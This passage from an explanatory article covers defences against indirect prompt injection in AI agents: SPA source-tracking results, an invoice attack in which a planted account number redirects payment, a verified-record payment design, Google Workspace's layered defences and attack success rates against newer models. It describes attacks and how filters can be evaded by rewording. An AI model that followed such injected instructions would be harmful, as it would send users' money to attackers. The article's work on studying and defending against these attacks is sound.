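Without source tracking, four attacks succeeded, all in banking tasks. Source tracking stopped those four but reduced the share of completed tasks by 24 percentage points. About 53 percent of the runs with tracking ended because a plan broke a tracking rule, usually by passing untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Many ordinary jobs, including paying an invoice, do this.

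Hiding the tool descriptions hurt performance even more. The planning model had to describe the tools it needed, and separate software tried to match those descriptions to the available tools. About three-quarters of runs failed at that stage. For an invoice agent with a handful of tools, having a person approve each tool's description is probably more practical.

The researchers also split the tasks into several requests, so that the agent had to reuse earlier results. Source tracking reduced the share of completed tasks from 62.5 to 35.3 percent and the attack success rate from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. SPA had rejected the plan in at least two of the attacks still counted as successful, so the scoring software may have misclassified them. When an earlier result was available, the agent with source tracking retrieved it 89.9 percent of the time, so hiding the contents from the planning model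 didn't usually stop it from finding what it needed.

A fixed plan alone stopped nearly every attack, but the attacks were injected commands, which a fixed plan is good at stopping. These results may therefore understate the value of source tracking. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that they still need to test attacks in which a false value, such as an account number, ends up in a later tool call.

### When the outsider supplies the account number

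*SPA* gives an example of why the plan isn't enough. On Monday, a user asks an agent to retrieve a company's invoice and remember the details, and on Tuesday, to pay it. The agent sensibly plans to retrieve the details, take the amount and account number, and send the payment. But an attacker has put a different account number on the invoice, so the money goes to the attacker even though every step is what the user wanted.

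A fixed plan protects the order of the steps but not the values that go into them. An older plan-first system, f-secure, has this gap because it doesn't check the trustworthiness of every tool's inputs.

SPA's source tracking would block Tuesday's payment if the payment tool required trusted inputs. But applying that rule strictly would also block a legitimate payment to Harrow, because the £4,200 comes from Harrow's invoice too, and no internal record can show what Harrow is charging before it sends the bill.

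Girrens and Wang suggest setting different requirements for different inputs, and trusting a value more once it has passed an explicit check. An invoice agent could then accept an amount from the supplier but take the account number only from a record that somebody has verified.

### A safer route for Harrow's invoice

The invoice agent does nearly the same job every time, so a programmer can write its plan in advance: read the invoice, find the supplier, check the amount, draft the bill and request approval. Because a model doesn't have to choose these steps, the agent avoids some of the planning failures that SPA had on more varied tasks.

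A reading model with no tools fills in a form with the supplier's name, tax number, invoice number, amount and date. The form has no field for a bank account. Ordinary software uses the tax number to find the supplier and passes Harrow's supplier number to the payment tool. The accounting system then gets the bank account from the verified supplier record.

An outsider could still put another supplier's name and tax number on a false invoice. If the software accepted these details, the money would go to that supplier's confirmed account. The mistake would be expensive, but the outsider would gain nothing. An attacker who was also an approved supplier could gain, so the company still needs to check that it ordered the goods.

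The amount has to come from Harrow, but software can compare it with the purchase order and send any difference to a person. The payment date comes from the mail server's arrival time and the terms in the supplier record, so a ten-day payment deadline written on the invoice doesn't affect it.

The agent may also need to acknowledge the invoice. Software can send a standard message to the address in the supplier record, with only the invoice number and date filled in. A reading error could then put the wrong number in the message, but the agent couldn't send Harrow a competitor's prices.

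Bank details do change, so the company needs a way to update them. Suppose an email that appears to come from Harrow gives a new account. The agent can request the change but can't edit the record. A clerk phones a contact whose number was on file before the email arrived and asks them to read out the new account details. Asking only whether Harrow has changed banks isn't enough, because the answer could be yes even if the account in the email belongs to an attacker. Until Harrow confirms the details, the accounting system holds payments to Harrow and keeps the old record.

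In SPA's terms, the phone call makes only one value in the email more trustworthy, so the company should also check any change to the payment terms in the same email before accepting it.

Before the payment goes out, an approval screen could show the clerk this:

| Value | Where it came from | What the clerk can check |
|---|---|---|
| Account ending 4471 | Harrow's supplier record | Who confirmed the account by phone, and when it last changed |
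| £4,200 | Harrow's invoice | The page image the model read, next to the purchase order |
| Payment on 1 July | Arrival on 1 June plus 30 days | The mail server's time and the stored payment terms |
| Explanation of anything unusual | The agent | The original text behind the explanation |

Ordinary software should fill in the first three rows, and the clerk should be able to approve the payment without reading the agent's explanation.

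Under this arrangement, a dishonest employee could still change the verified record, a criminal could take over Harrow's phone number, and Harrow could bill for timber it never delivered. But an outsider who misleads the reading model can no longer choose which account gets the money.

### Approvals that people still read

People can easily stop paying attention when they approve drafts, because nearly all the drafts are correct. In the earlier example, a clerk who handles 100 invoices a day sees a hostile one only once every 100 days. By then the clerk has approved thousands of correct payments and has little reason to expect a wrong one.

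Asking for approval more often could make this worse. If the agent asks before opening the invoice, looking up the supplier and calculating the date, the clerk clicks three times before reaching the payment. Those steps can't move money, so the company can let the agent take them without asking and save the clerk's attention for payments and changes to records.

Payments also differ in how much attention they need. The clerk could approve invoices in a daily batch if they match purchase orders and the accounts to be paid haven't changed recently. A new bank account, an early payment date or an amount that doesn't match would require separate approval. An attacker who made an invoice look routine would gain little, because routine payments go to confirmed suppliers for goods the company ordered.

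A second employee should approve the clerk's change to bank details after seeing a record of the phone call. If both employees look only at the agent's summary, they can make the same mistake.

The company can also check whether clerks are reading what they approve. It could occasionally put harmless test invoices with wrong amounts in the queue and count how often clerks stop them. Its records may also help, since clerks who approve nearly everything within two seconds probably aren't comparing the page with the purchase order.

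Software can take over some of these decisions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now runs by default in auto mode, in which a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Auto mode also inspects tool outputs before the model acts on them. This relies less on a person's attention, but a classifier can make mistakes too, so it shouldn't replace the rule that payments go only to verified accounts.

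### Google Workspace's layers

A general office assistant can't follow one fixed plan because its tasks vary. The assistant in Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Docs, has to summarise a message for one user and draft a document for the next. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google combines several defences to protect it.

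Some limits are fixed rules. The assistant asks the user to confirm certain actions, software cleans up web addresses, and policies restrict how the assistant can combine tools. Cleaning up addresses could help against attacks like those on Copilot and Rovo, in which a web request carried private data out. A rule on combining tools might stop an assistant from reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside the company.

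Google manages these rules centrally, so it can respond to a new attack without waiting to retrain a model. For instance, it can change a setting to block a particular text pattern, though an attacker may be able to get around the block by changing the wording.

Other layers rely on machine learning. Google retrains classifiers to recognise new attacks, revises the instructions it gives to models that check for them, and trains Gemini to ignore injected commands. According to Gavish, training Gemini this way has reduced the success rate of attacks without making the model less efficient at ordinary work, but the post gives no rates.

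Google finds new attacks through human testers, automated attackers, rewards for outside researchers, and public reports. Its staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue. Another system then generates variations, and Google uses some to train its defences and keeps others for testing. Google says a faster process has increased its production of this synthetic data by 75 percent, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks it stops.

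Google also runs simulated attacks on its Workspace apps with and without each new defence. This is the right way to test whether a defence helps, but it can't show how the apps would handle an attack very different from those in the catalogue.

Layers of defense protect best when they fail for different reasons. If two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks independently, only 1 percent get past both. If the same wording defeats both filters, as many as 10 percent could get through. A filter and a limit on payments are less likely to share a weakness, because the limit doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

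### Why companies still call it unsolved

Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem that you solve and move on from. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved.

The Decoder's own headline is more hopeful, and there is a basis for it. With Anthropic's protections, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result would have seemed unlikely a year earlier, and it gives companies choosing an agent a reason to prefer a newer model.

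But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. Real attackers also won't draw their methods from that sample. In September, Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against the same model, Opus 5, both with and without the injection probes. That attacker had 200 tries per scenario and had practised on the test, advantages that few criminals would have against a particular company. The result still shows how much a model's apparent safety depends on the setting and the attacker.

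An agent that interprets strangers' text and acts on it will need regular testing and occasional repairs. Some specific harms are easier to rule out. For example, a furniture maker can't guarantee that the model reading its invoices will never follow instructions in one, but it can have its accounting system block every payment to an account that nobody has confirmed.
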